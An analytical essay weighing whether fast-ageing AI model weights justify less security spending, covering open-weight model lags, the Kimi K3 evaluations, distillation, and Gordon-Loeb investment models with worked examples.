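In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord made a more specific case that stolen weights would lose importance. At the time, the press was reporting that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains, and OpenAI had just shown that its o1 model did better on hard mathematics when it spent more computing on each answer. Ord asked what would follow if developers scaled up inference instead of training.

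Suppose the amount of computing used for training levels off at about GPT-4's level, while developers use 100 times more computing for each answer. The best systems would get much better, but stealing the weights would still save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord estimated that this cost falls about fourfold a year. The thief would also have to pay for the long answers, which would supply much of the system's ability. Running the model at the scale companies run their leading models would cost far more than the thief had saved on training.

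Ord's appendix gives a rough formula for the total computing a model uses over its life:

C ≈ ND + P + dNI

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, P is the computing used in later stages of training, d is the number of answers, and I is the number of tokens in each answer. For a GPT-4-level model, Ord assumes that N is 10¹², D is 10¹³ and I is 1,000. On those figures, inference has used more computing than pre-training after about 10 billion answers.

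These numbers also show that the argument depends heavily on what the thief wants. The table leaves out P and compares a thief who needs 10 million answers with one who serves a mass market.

| Answers | Tokens per answer | Inference relative to pre-training | Share of total computing the thief avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.001 times | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 0.1 times | 91% |
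| 100 billion | 1,000 | 10 times | 9% |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | 1,000 times | 0.1% |

Longer answers make theft almost pointless for a company that wants to rival ChatGPT with stolen weights. But a group that wants 10 million answers still avoids nine tenths of the cost, even when each answer is 100 times longer. Ord notes that someone with a single question could let the model generate trillions of tokens before inference made much difference to the total cost. His argument is therefore a good explanation of why a commercial rival might not bother to steal a model, but it is much weaker for a small group with a few valuable tasks.

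### Whether training has levelled off

Ord presented the plateau as one possibility, and later evidence is mostly against it. According to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that continues, a $1 billion model's successor will cost $3.5 billion a year later. If the cost of matching the old model falls fourfold over that year, stealing its weights will then save a thief $250 million. Each copy loses value quickly, but the newest weights on the developer's servers are worth more to a thief every year.

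That figure is an average over several years and could hide a recent slowdown. With hardware improving 1.3-fold a year, 3.5 times the money buys about 4.5 times the computing. This is close to the fivefold yearly growth in pre-training that Ord quotes for 2020 to 2024, before the suspected plateau. The large R&D budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with continued growth, but they also cover salaries and experiments, so they can't be used to work out how much computing went into any one model.

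The other half of Ord's scenario has held up better. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Higher inference spending was associated with about half the progress on the science test, but much less of the progress in mathematics and programming. They suggest that one reason may be reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Its results are stored in the weights, so a thief gets them without paying for that training.

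Ord also considered a future in which developers use long reasoning mainly to train better models. His example is DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero. It searched through thousands of possible continuations to find strong moves, and DeepMind trained it to predict those moves without searching. After 40 days of repeating this, the program was roughly as good as a professional without searching and stronger than any human with it. Anyone who copied the final weights would have had a professional-level player without paying for the training or the search.

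Ord was unsure whether language models could keep improving in this way for long. If they can, developers will pay for more of the reasoning during training, and weights will become more valuable to steal, the opposite of what he predicted for the plateau. Testing which has happened would require knowing how much computing power was used to train the leading closed models of 2026, and there appear to be no reliable public estimates.

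## Open-weight models as substitutes for stolen ones

The argument's third premise is that open-weight models are soon almost as capable as a closed one. If so, few people would pay much or risk prison to steal a model when they could download a similar one for free. The free alternative would also limit what the closed model's owner can charge.

Suppose a firm earns $10 from a task using a closed model and $9 using an open-weight model that costs $1 to run. The firm keeps $8 with the open-weight model, so it will pay at most $2 to use the closed one. A thief who can run a stolen copy of the closed model for $1 keeps $9, only $1 more than with the open-weight model. Over a million tasks, the theft is worth $1 million, minus the cost of the break-in.

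If the open-weight model can't do the task at all, the owner can charge up to $10, and the stolen copy is worth $9 a task more than the download. Two models with similar average scores can differ this way on the hardest tasks, so average scores are a poor guide to what a thief with a hard task would gain.

The gain from stealing a model also lasts only until an open-weight model matches it. If the open-weight lag, the time this takes after the closed model's release, is four months, someone who steals the model a month after release is three months ahead of people who wait for an open-weight equivalent.

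### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models for Epoch AI in May 2026, using its Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated the index many times from resampled test results. They counted an open-weight model as matching an earlier best model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

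This rule favors open-weight models. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. That was above GPT-5 (150.0), released the previous August, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

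Other researchers have used different tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum analysis, covers 17 tests and counts the months between the first closed model to pass a given score and the first open-weight one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking ability. Epoch AI has since built a separate index for the same field, and Barry used it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to place GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The most recent figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

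| Measurement | Tests | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
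| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

The largest difference in the table is between public and private tests, with the measured lag almost twice as long on the private ones. Private tests are harder to prepare for, whereas anyone can read the questions in a public test, so a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. But the private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up at the host can lower the score. OpenAI also had access to some of the FrontierMath material, which may have raised the closed models' scores on two of the eight private tests.

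AISI's range combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, but a long attack is closer to what a real intruder does.

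AISI also warned against applying its results to other abilities, and that caution looks justified. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly. Findings on the trend also differ. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shortened since 2025, while *How far behind are open models* found that the lag across its tests had grown since R1 came out in January 2025.

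### The lag a thief cares about

Every figure in the table is for a closed model that an open-weight one has already matched. A thief wants to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best model, and nobody can measure that yet. The wait may be longer than the last one if closed models have just made an unusually large advance. AISI made this point about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

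An open-weight model can also have a short lag and still be much less capable than the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and found in June that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. By the time Tom's Hardware published *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between, so the gap did not necessarily double. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro was well behind the best closed model in ability, despite a lag of 93 days.

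Edwards and Emberson's own figures support the same conclusion. They put the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. They also note that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, which no outside index includes. A thief inside a developer's network would probably want those models' weights most.

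### Why some papers give 6 to 12 months

Longer estimates of the lag often come from older data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states that open-weight models trail by 6 to 12 months. It appeared in March 2026 but cites work from 2024 and 2025 for this figure. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) quotes a range of 5 to 22 months from a 2024 Epoch AI report, which was already out of date when DeepSeek's R1 appeared. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives 4 to 8 months, based on other organisations' data, and reports that the gap has narrowed over two years.

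Casper and colleagues' range may still be roughly right despite its old source, because the gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests falls within it. A stolen model would probably stay ahead on real work for six to ten months rather than three or four, since developers prepare less for real work than for public tests. *How far behind are open models* suggests, as speculation, that the practical gap is even larger than the private tests indicate, because big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

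### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 seemed to show that the lag had almost disappeared. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 immediately beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). In a broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and cost 40% less. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that the Chinese lag had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

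Fedasiuk's claim is defensible if you accept Moonshot's own results. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that these generally put Kimi K3 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship until June, so by those results Kimi K3 was level with Anthropic's best model of only weeks before. But thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot ran all its tests at maximum effort, which typically uses far more tokens than Fable or Sol need on similar tests. He estimates the true lag at at least four months and probably six.

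Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked models to write programs exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading US models achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

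Kimi K3 did better in the simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Their results are preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests they could run.

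Whether Kimi K3 can replace a stolen frontier model therefore depends on the task. Someone building a website could probably use it and notice little difference. A criminal who wanted working attacks on a modern browser would still have needed one of the closed models, with its safeguards removed.

Prices show a similar split. According to Flanders-China, Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $0.95 for the open-weight Kimi K3, $1.06 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI charged only slightly more than the price of Kimi K3, while Anthropic could still charge nearly three times as much.

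Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that built Anthropic's business. They describe a widespread fear that models will become interchangeable and that the leading developers' profit margins will collapse. But Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the quarter when both models were new. Its growth slowed, perhaps partly because of competition from open-weight models, but many customers still thought the better model was worth paying for.

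Some customers may stop caring about the gap between open and frontier models once a free model is good enough. One programmer who commented on *How far behind are open models* has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses a small Qwen model, partly because its limits force him to keep track of his own code. A thief with modest needs could likewise use an open model instead of stealing a frontier one, even if the frontier model is far ahead.

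### Whether stolen weights can be sold

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee applies this reasoning to the market for stolen weights. He thinks another state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model. But he doubts that the weights have much financial value, because open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind, and the buyer could not profit by selling access to the model and would learn little from the weights about how to build the next one. Banerjee calls the post hastily written, so its claims are best read as hypotheses.

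Banerjee's case against selling access to a stolen model rests on economies of scale. A thief with fewer chips than OpenAI would pay more to produce each answer and could not match OpenAI's price. If the stolen model was not yet on sale, the owner could release it and win the customers back. Selling access publicly would also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to react to a secret passphrase, then type the passphrase into a suspicious service to see whether the model reacts.

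The cost argument is weaker than he makes it sound. Sevilla and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 imply that OpenAI spent only about $2 billion to $2.4 billion on inference for paying customers, who brought in $6 billion. The rest of its inference spending went to free users. A thief serving only paying customers could have spent at least twice as much as OpenAI on each answer and still matched its prices. OpenAI could have responded by cutting prices, but the cut would have applied to all its customers and so would itself have been a large private loss.

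Competition from hosts of open-weight models is a stronger obstacle. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI handled for outside programmers at the end of March. Such hosts sell legally and compete with one another on price. A seller of stolen weights would have only a few months to offer something clearly better than the hosts' models to customers willing to take a legal risk.

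Banerjee's conclusion is thus convincing when the thief wants to make money from a model already on sale. He makes exceptions for three kinds of thief, none of whom needs to find a buyer: rivals who could use an unreleased model to speed up their research, people who want a model without safeguards, and activists who would publish the weights on principle.

### Distillation as an alternative to theft

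A rival can gain some of a closed model's ability through distillation, without breaking into any system. Using ordinary accounts, the rival sends the closed model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It pays usage fees and risks losing the accounts. The resulting model is an imitation, but the rival owns its weights and can develop them further.

In September, US security agencies accused six China-based firms of using distillation to copy the abilities of closed models, eSecurity Planet reported. If the agencies were right, the firms thought those models still had abilities worth copying and had found an easier way to get them than stealing the weights. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation.

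Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's performance comes from distillation, or copying other models' answers, and how much comes from Moonshot's own engineers, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. The article also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios both called distillation stealing. thezvi calls the model "somewhat distilled".

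The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. If closed services block most requests for attack code, a rival would collect few good examples to train on. Distillation would then work well for everyday abilities but badly for the dangerous ones that developers restrict. This explanation is untested, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking ability.

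Open-weight developers can distil closed models by training on their outputs, so the open-weight lag depends partly on how well closed developers protect those outputs. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Tom's Hardware estimates that the Chinese lag could grow from the current three to six months to about nine months if these measures and tighter limits on chips take effect. Blocking distillation would then make the weights more attractive to steal.

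### What copying leaves out

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, answered an early form of this argument in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025. People were asking why anyone should guard weights when DeepSeek had apparently matched OpenAI's o1 for a few million dollars. Brundage replied that the full cost was much higher and that o1 was no longer the leading model. GPT-4.5 had cost far more to train, and he expected it to become much more capable than DeepSeek's models after further training. He argued that by the time DeepSeek could afford such a model, US companies would be further ahead, provided the government kept its limits on chip exports.

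He made a similar point about distillation. Even if DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on o1's answers, which he did not think anyone had proved, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. An attacker might also need the base model underneath a finished product, which training on the product's answers does not reproduce.

The results for Kimi K3 support Brundage's main point. Eighteen months after R1, the best open-weight model was far stronger than anything available when he wrote, yet it could not complete any of the most serious browser attacks. His forecast about the size of the lead is harder to judge, because some chips got past the limits. According to Transformer, Kratsios believes Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that it smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

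Brundage also proposed that security should make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. This standard partly supports the argument from ageing. Once a free download matches a model, recreating it costs almost nothing, so even weak protection makes theft the worse option. Recreating the newest model may cost billions, so its protection has to be much stronger. A developer that follows Brundage's rule would guard its latest weights heavily and could relax that protection as open-weight models caught up. It would still need to build the strong protection first, because it would always have a newest model to guard.

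### Whether developers will keep releasing weights

The third premise also depends on a supply of new open-weight models, and developers can stop releasing them at any time. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. It later published Muse Spark Open, which scored below Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 on a coding test, according to The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play*. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max as available only through paid access.

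Companies mostly publish weights because it helps their business. Scientific American suggests that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights so the model could reach more users than Moonshot's own computers could serve, helping it compete with US developers that have much more computing power. Moonshot would have less reason to do this if it acquired more chips or took the lead. A shortage of chips could also slow releases. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000.

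Governments could restrict open-weight models too. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration was reportedly considering sanctions against companies that distil American models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, predicted that the administration would deliberately create legal uncertainty for users of Chinese open-weight models. He also argued that, without a major advance in safety techniques, the national security risks of publishing frontier weights were becoming too severe.

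David Sacks, a prominent defender of open models, replied that using legal uncertainty against competitors would be "completely unacceptable". He accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to remove their open-source rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that free models are good for chips and data centres, and that relying on a single model would leave the world more vulnerable to attack. Ball and Huang both work for companies with money at stake, though Ball said he was not speaking for OpenAI.

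A ban on new open-weight releases would not remove the models people have already downloaded, but those models would stop improving. If the best free model is six months behind the frontier when releases end, it will be 18 months behind a year later. Someone who steals a frontier model after the ban could keep an advantage for years over everyone who relies on free downloads, even as the stolen copy falls behind its owner's newer models. The restrictions Ball foresees, but says he does not like, would therefore give developers a stronger reason to guard their closed weights.

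## How lower value changes what a developer spends on security

When an AI model loses value quickly, its owner has less to lose from theft and so less reason to pay for security. How much less also depends on how much each extra dollar of security lowers the chance of theft. Economists have a standard model for this kind of decision.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Their examples include customer lists and strategic plans. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, reads the term broadly enough to include algorithms and intellectual property, so it can reasonably cover model weights too. The model uses four quantities:

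- L is the company's loss from a successful theft, multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one.
- v is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company adds nothing to its existing security.
- z is the extra amount the company spends.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after that spending.

The company chooses z to make this as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

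The net benefit of security spending is the expected loss it avoids minus its cost. If a company would lose $100 million from a theft and can cut the chance of theft from 30% to 20% for $4 million, it avoids $10 million of expected loss, for a net benefit of $6 million.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar spent on security buys less protection than the last. Their simplest formula for this is S = v/(αz + 1), where v is the chance of theft without the spending, S is the chance after spending z, and α measures how effective the spending is. If α is 0.1 per $1 million, spending $10 million halves the chance of theft, but reducing it to a tenth of its original level takes $90 million.

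The company should stop when another dollar of security would avoid only a dollar of expected loss. With this formula, the best amount to spend is:

z* = (√(vLα) − 1)/α

If vLα is 1 or less, even the first dollar isn't worth spending, and z* is zero. The effect of a fall in value depends on how large L is. When L is very large, halving it cuts spending by about 29%, because spending grows roughly with the square root of L. When L is small, halving it can cut spending to zero.

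### The 37% limit

In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of formulas, a company should never spend more than 1/e (about 37%) of its expected loss vL. For the simple formula above, the limit is 25%, which the company reaches when vLα equals 4. A 30% chance of losing $1 billion would justify spending at most $110 million under the general limit and $75 million under the simple formula.

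This is not a general rule for security spending. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives a formula that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and can justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Without one technical condition, the figure comes close to 100%. In his examples, more spending remains worthwhile until the risk is almost gone. He also pointed out that nobody has shown that Gordon and Loeb's formulas describe any real threat.

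The limit also assumes that a company can buy security in small amounts. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs weaken the limit, and that large enough fixed costs would make the company invest nothing. Those costs could be large for SL5, which may need a purpose-built facility. Gordon and Loeb also leave out catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because a company facing those would want to pay extra to avoid the risk.

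Their second family of formulas, S = v^(αz+1), describes information that becomes extremely expensive to protect when it is very exposed. In one example with a loss of $400,000, extra spending pays only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. If the loss were $200,000, extra spending would not pay at any value of v. A developer whose weights are very exposed to a leading intelligence agency might spend nothing on stopping it because the agency would probably get in anyway. That decision would look like a response to ageing models even if the models kept their value for decades.

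### Adding depreciation

Gordon and Loeb treat the loss as fixed, though they note that it would normally change over time. The example below adds depreciation to their model. All its inputs are illustrative because there appear to be no public figures for how much developers spend on protecting weights or how much that spending lowers the risk.

Suppose a model is worth V = $2 billion to its developer at launch and loses half its remaining value every h months. A thief tries once to steal the weights, and the attempt is equally likely to come at any time in the first 12 months. If it succeeds, the developer loses a share θ of the value that remains.

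θ is less than 1 because the developer still has the model after the theft. Zhang and Zhang make a similar point when they call a model "non-rival", meaning that one person's use of it does not use it up. A state that runs a copy in secret may take no customers from the developer, so θ could be close to zero. A criminal who posts the weights online could take many. The example uses θ = 0.1.

Averaging the remaining value over the year gives:

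L = θV × h/(12 ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−12/h))

With v = 0.3 and α = 0.1 per $1 million, the results are:

| | Value halves every 12 months | Value halves every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's loss from a theft (L) | $144 million | $84 million |
| Expected loss without extra spending (vL) | $43 million | $25 million |
| Best extra spending (z*) | $10.8 million | $5.9 million |
| Chance of theft after that spending | 14% | 19% |

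A model that ages three times as fast justifies 45% less spending on security. This supports the claim that faster ageing weakens the case for guarding model weights, but the developer should still spend almost $6 million on top of its existing security.

Depreciation can have a larger effect on projects with high fixed costs. In the example, the best level of spending leaves the developer $11.7 million better off when value halves every 12 months, but only $3.5 million better off when it halves every four months. If setting up the system cost another $5 million, the project would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

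Depreciation matters much less if thieves strike early, as anyone who wants the weights for their commercial value would try to do. If the attempt always comes in the first month after launch, the developer should spend $14.1 million with the longer half-life and $13.5 million with the shorter one. Fast ageing might also discourage some thieves from trying, which would lower L because L includes the probability of an attempt.

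### One security system for many models

The example so far covers only one model, but the same building, access controls and security staff can also protect the developer's later models.

Suppose each model's value halves every four months, and the developer releases a new $2 billion model just as often. A thief who enters the network at a random time then always finds a model less than four months old. The newest model's value falls from $2 billion to $1 billion before the next one replaces it, and averages $1.44 billion over the year. That is the same average as for a single model whose value halves every 12 months, so L returns to $144 million and the best spending to $10.8 million.

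This calculation leaves out whatever older models still earn. It also assumes that successors are no more valuable than their predecessors. If their value at launch grew 3.5-fold a year, in line with the recent growth in training costs, L would be about $232 million and the best amount to spend on security would be about $16 million. A developer could then have good reason to spend more even though each model aged quickly.

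Security equipment also lasts for more than one year. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to allow for this. In the extended model, the security system depreciates while the value it protects stays constant. That is close to the situation of a developer who keeps replacing its flagship with an equally valuable model.

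With the simple formula, the best value for the security system is:

K* = (√(vLα/(r + δ)) − 1)/α

Here r is the yearly return the company could earn on its money elsewhere, and δ is the share of the system's value that is lost each year. Krutilla and colleagues suggest that r + δ typically lies between 0.13 and 0.53. In the original model the sum is effectively 1, as if the whole system had to be replaced every year.

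For the developer with regular releases, these values have the following effect:

| r + δ | Best value of the system | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | $10.8 million | $10.8 million | 14% |
| 0.53 | $18.6 million | $9.8 million | 10% |
| 0.13 | $47.7 million | $6.2 million | 5% |

The developer gets more protection for less money each year because it does not have to buy a new security system for every model. The benefit is smaller in practice because the developer must still pay guards and monitoring staff every year. Krutilla and colleagues cite one estimate that running costs make up about 45% of spending on information technology.

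### When security delays a release

Some costs recur with every model. Suppose two developers each have $144 million at stake, and preparing the protection for a new model costs $3 million. The developer that releases one model a year pays $3 million a year, and the one that releases three pays $9 million.

Brundage argues that security burdens AI companies mainly by slowing research and product releases, and less through direct spending. If a company limits access to the weights, some employees will find it harder to contribute. If it restricts information about its methods, fewer people can spot a problem or suggest a solution. A company whose closest competitor was a few months behind could not accept a measure that halved the speed of its research.

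Delaying a release for security checks costs more when the model loses value quickly. Suppose a finished model waits a week for these checks while rivals keep improving. If its value halves every 12 months, a $2 billion model loses about $26 million. If its value halves every four months, it loses $78 million, and a developer with three such releases a year loses $234 million. Even perfect security would save that developer only $43 million a year in expected losses from theft, so the delays would not be worth it. For the single longer-lived model, a week's delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of theft by more than about 60%.

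These figures overstate the cost of delaying a release, because the developer still earns money from its previous flagship during the delay. OpenAI made a gross profit of about $0.5 billion a month while GPT-5 was its flagship, but it would not have lost all of that by releasing GPT-5 later. A developer can also do much of the security work during training, or accept one delay to build a system that then protects several models without delaying their release.

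Even with those corrections, the argument from ageing is strongest here. It gives developers a good commercial reason to resist security measures that slow every release, but a much weaker reason to avoid investing in a shared system. This also makes the descriptive claim harder to test, because a developer could spend heavily on security and still reject the measures that would most reduce the risk. Developers do sometimes seem willing to accept delay, if the report that Anthropic postponed its next training run is right.

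### Adding harm to other people

The analysis so far covers only the developer's own loss. Suppose a theft also causes $10 billion of harm to other people, and this harm does not shrink as the model ages. It could be a certain harm of $10 billion or a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, since the two are equivalent in the Gordon-Loeb model.

Adding the $10 billion to L gives the level of spending that is best for society, about $164 million, whether the model's market value halves every 12 months or every four. The chance of theft would then be under 2%, compared with 14% or 19% when the developer considers only its own loss.

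Ageing accounts for very little of the gap between what the developer spends on security and what would be best for society. The developer spends $5.9 million on a fast-ageing model. Even if the model never lost any value, it would spend only $8.6 million more, for a total of $14.5 million, which is still about $150 million short of the best amount for society. The rest of the gap arises because other people would suffer most of the damage.

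The small cut in security spending caused by ageing can still do a lot of harm, because the first dollars of security are the most effective. When the developer lowers its spending from $10.8 million to $5.9 million, the chance of theft rises by about 4.5 percentage points. This saves the developer $4.9 million but raises the expected harm to everyone else by almost $450 million.

Harm to other people can also make delays worthwhile for society when they aren't for the developer. Three week-long delays would cost the developer up to $234 million a year, more than it could ever recover. But if they cut the yearly chance of theft from 30% to 27%, they would prevent about $300 million of expected losses, mostly to other people.

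Economists have long recognised this problem in ordinary computer security. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that companies may rationally invest too little because some of the damage from cyberattacks falls on others. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended the original model to include such damage in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), and found that the best spending for society exceeds the company's own best spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss.

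The figure of 37% of the expected external loss is only an upper limit. In the worked example it is about $1.1 billion, seven times the actual difference. Krutilla and colleagues draw a more useful conclusion from the same research, which is that once the external harm is about 1.7 times the company's own loss, the most that society could justify spending is more than the company's entire expected loss. No company would choose to spend that much on its own account. In the example, the external harm is over 100 times the developer's loss, and the best spending for society is more than six times what the developer expects to lose.

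Legal liability could close part of the gap. If the developer had to pay for a tenth of the external harm, its optimal security spending on the fast-ageing model would rise from $5.9 million to $47 million. This would work only if someone discovered the theft and traced the harm to it. Brundage notes that a company may face no consequences if the public never learns it was hacked.

Brundage also suggests that governments and companies could share the cost of developing better security. In the model, this would raise α. If shared research made each dollar ten times as effective, the developer would spend $4 million instead of $5.9 million on the fast-ageing model, and the chance of theft would still fall from 19% to 6%. Cheaper protection could greatly reduce the risk even if the developer valued its models the same.

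### How much the inputs matter

The table changes one input at a time. The last column adds $10 billion of external harm that does not decay, unless otherwise noted in the row. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Input changed | Developer's best spending, 12-month half-life | Developer's best spending, 4-month half-life | Society's best spending, 4-month half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
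| None | 10.8 | 5.9 | 164 |
| Developer loses 3% of remaining value (θ = 0.03) | 1.4 | 0 | 163 |
| Developer loses 50% of remaining value (θ = 0.5) | 36.5 | 25.5 | 167 |
| Existing security is better (v = 0.1) | 2.0 | 0 | 90 |
| Extra security is less effective (α = 0.01) | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| External harm is $1 billion | 10.8 | 5.9 | 47 |
| External harm halves every 12 months | 10.8 | 5.9 | 138 |
| External harm halves every 4 months | 10.8 | 5.9 | 103 |

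The developer's spending depends heavily on θ, the share of the model's remaining value that it loses if the model is stolen. If θ is below about 4%, the developer should spend nothing extra on a model with a four-month half-life. With a 12-month half-life, the threshold is about 2%. If θ is between these thresholds, shortening the half-life from 12 months to four removes the developer's whole reason to spend extra. Someone who expects the thief to be a state with no interest in selling the model could reasonably put θ in this range.

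The row for less effective security may be closest to the situation with SL5. If it takes $100 million to halve the chance of theft, the developer should spend nothing, while the best amount for society rises to $450 million. Higher security costs widen the gap in this case, but society would also stop spending if protection became expensive enough.

Even if the harm a stolen model can do halves every four months, as fast as its market value, the best security spending for society is still $103 million, more than 17 times the best spending for the developer. The gap is small only if the external harm is small. With lasting external harm of $100 million, for example, the best spending for society would be $13.5 million.

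Theft costs other than lost sales also weaken the effect of ageing. Suppose investigations, lawsuits and lost trust cost the developer another $50 million no matter when the theft happens. Its optimal security spending then falls from $14.1 million to $10.1 million as the half-life shortens from 12 months to four, a drop of 29%, compared with 45% in the original example.

### Copy protection in computer games

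Computer games are an example of a product that earns much of its money soon after launch and whose owner pays to prevent copying. Many publishers use Denuvo, software that makes unauthorised copies harder to run. When someone removes or bypasses the protection, players call the result a crack.

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a game cracked in its release week earned about 20% less than it would have with its protection intact. A crack after six weeks cost about 5%, and one after 12 weeks cost almost nothing.

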